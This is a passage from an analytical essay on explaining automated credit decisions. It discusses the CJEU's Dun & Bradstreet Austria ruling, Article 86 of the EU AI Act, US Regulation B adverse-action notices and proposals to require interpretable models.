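Anyone who can run a lending model can test whether "You would have been approved if you had earned £10,000 more" is true. Bordt and colleagues conclude that there is no ground truth for deciding which explanation is right, because a complicated black box has no single true reason for its decision. This seems too strong for explanations that can be tested in this way. But many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and running the model doesn't show which of them the bank ought to mention. The bank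 can therefore choose the one least harmful to itself without saying anything false.

They also argue that an examiner who can check an explanation doesn't need it. Checking it requires querying the model, and if she can do that, she can test the model for discrimination directly with cases she chooses. This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her will rarely get to run its model, so she depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her.

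### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's highest court had yet to settle how far the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires explanations. The court addressed this in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). According to heise online's *ECJ*, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. Under the GDPR, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, had failed to provide it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the EU court exactly what the company had to do.

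The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. The description must also be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* explains that handing over a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

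This ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A company couldn't comply by giving the customer a file of weights she can't read, or a readable explanation based on her income if it had never used her income. A company can meet both requirements in a paragraph if it uses a short scoring formula, but it may be unable to if it uses a large black box, because researchers haven't yet found descriptions of such models that are both accurate and short.

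heise online reports that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. If the company sent a list of SHAP values, the customer might learn which data it used, but the full version of SHAP can give credit to a fact the model doesn't use, as it did to the district in the example about arrests. She wouldn't learn how the company used her data, because she couldn't learn from a value of −8 for "address" how the procedure treats addresses or whom the company has compared her with. A company with an additive model could add that information and probably comply. For a black box with many interactions, attributions alone look inadequate, though the Court did not rule on any particular method.

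The Court was more receptive to counterfactuals. It accepted that telling a customer how far different data would have changed her result might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. Wachter and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2017. This standard is lower than "the procedure and principles actually applied" suggests, because a true counterfactual can leave out most of the procedure.

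Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The judgment's headnote lists verification of the accuracy of the information among its subjects. Verification matters because a customer without access to the procedure can judge whether an explanation is clear but not whether it is true.

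### Article 86 of the AI Act

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output, so a bank can't avoid it just by having an employee approve each refusal. The article, whose text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

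It is harder to say when this right begins. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules on classification and the duties of companies now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not mention it. A law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, then, the right to an explanation is already in force.

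A bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the annex, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 but did not. The bank could also cite Article 111, which says that if a high-risk system was in service before the postponed rules start, the Act covers its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt every credit model now in use until its design changes significantly. The courts have not resolved these arguments, so applicants can't yet count on the right to an explanation.

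Article 86 clearly requires explanations to be intelligible. It doesn't contain the words "actually applied", though an explanation that misstated the system's role could hardly be "meaningful". Its main limitation is that it may not require an explanation of why the system produced its output. A bank might write, "Our system gave you a score of 50, we refuse anyone below 60, and an employee confirmed the refusal." This would faithfully describe the system's role, but it wouldn't tell the applicant why she scored 50. If "main elements of the decision" includes the reasons for the score, the bank would have to add them. SHAP values could help with that if they were accurate and the bank explained the comparison behind them. They wouldn't be enough on their own, because they don't describe what the bank did with the score.

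Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

### American notices of credit refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the reasons must be specific and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) tells lenders not to rely on the checklist when the reasons listed do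 not accurately or specifically identify the real ones. Otherwise, a lender might tick a familiar reason that any applicant would find plausible, regardless of how its model reached the decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B puts accuracy ahead of plausibility. A lender must disclose the actual reason for denying credit (for example, the age of the applicant's car), even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. So the explanation must be faithful about which factors mattered, but only has to be clear enough for the applicant to recognise them.

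This law suits feature attribution best of the three. The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. For an additive score, these differences from the average are SHAP values with two different reference groups. The applicant who earns £30,000 would be told about her income under the first method and mainly about her address under the second. The law therefore gives the lender part of the discretion that worries Bordt and colleagues, even when the scoring formula is simple.

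A lender that reports the features with the top SHAP values as its reasons takes a greater risk when the model is a black box. If the model never used one of those features, the notice fails to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender would have to check each reason against the model, for instance by changing the applicant's income while keeping everything else the same. Even this check might miss a factor that matters only in combination with another.

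The regulation's wording has changed less than the agency's guidance on it. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month and has dismissed most of its enforcement actions. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new circular of 5 May 2026 again holds lenders that use complex algorithms responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. If that report is right, the agency has returned to roughly the position it abandoned a year earlier. Lenders owed applicants accurate reasons throughout, because withdrawing a circular does not repeal the regulation,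 but they had less reason to fear federal enforcement if they gave poor ones.

### Requiring readable models

A legislature could also regulate the model itself. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, November 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who suggests that the law could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin had already suggested a similar rule for high-stakes decisions, along with a weaker one that would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

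Such a rule would matter most for credit and court records. It would not apply to chatbots, because no known readable model performs as well. Where it did apply, a lender could meet the Dun & Bradstreet standard by describing its formula in plain language.

The first difficulty is deciding what "as well" means. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, additive models did slightly worse than black boxes on average. A lender would call that a loss, but a regulator might call it equal performance. On a million applications, a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point means 5,000 more wrong decisions. Somebody would also have to search for the readable model, and a lender that wanted to keep its black box could search badly and report that none existed. Rudin's weaker rule has the same problem unless outsiders can repeat the search on the lender's data.

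Bordt and colleagues favour interpretable models where society is unwilling to give a black box's owner any discretion, but they also warn that restricting companies to simple models may impede innovation. They knew of no research on how well interpretable models work when the owner and the applicant have opposing interests. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, which seems likely because an owner can't easily misdescribe a published formula. But a lender could still choose among several equally accurate formulas and publish the one that looked best.

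The rule would also achieve little if companies could keep their readable models secret, as COMPAS's owner may be doing. A legislature that wanted defendants to benefit would have to require disclosure too, despite companies' worries about gaming and trade secrets.

Readability would not make a model fair either. The rule that flags anyone with three or more arrests is fully readable, yet it had a far higher false alarm rate for one group than for the other. Anyone could see how the rule produced that difference, but a legislature or a court would still have to decide whether to allow it.
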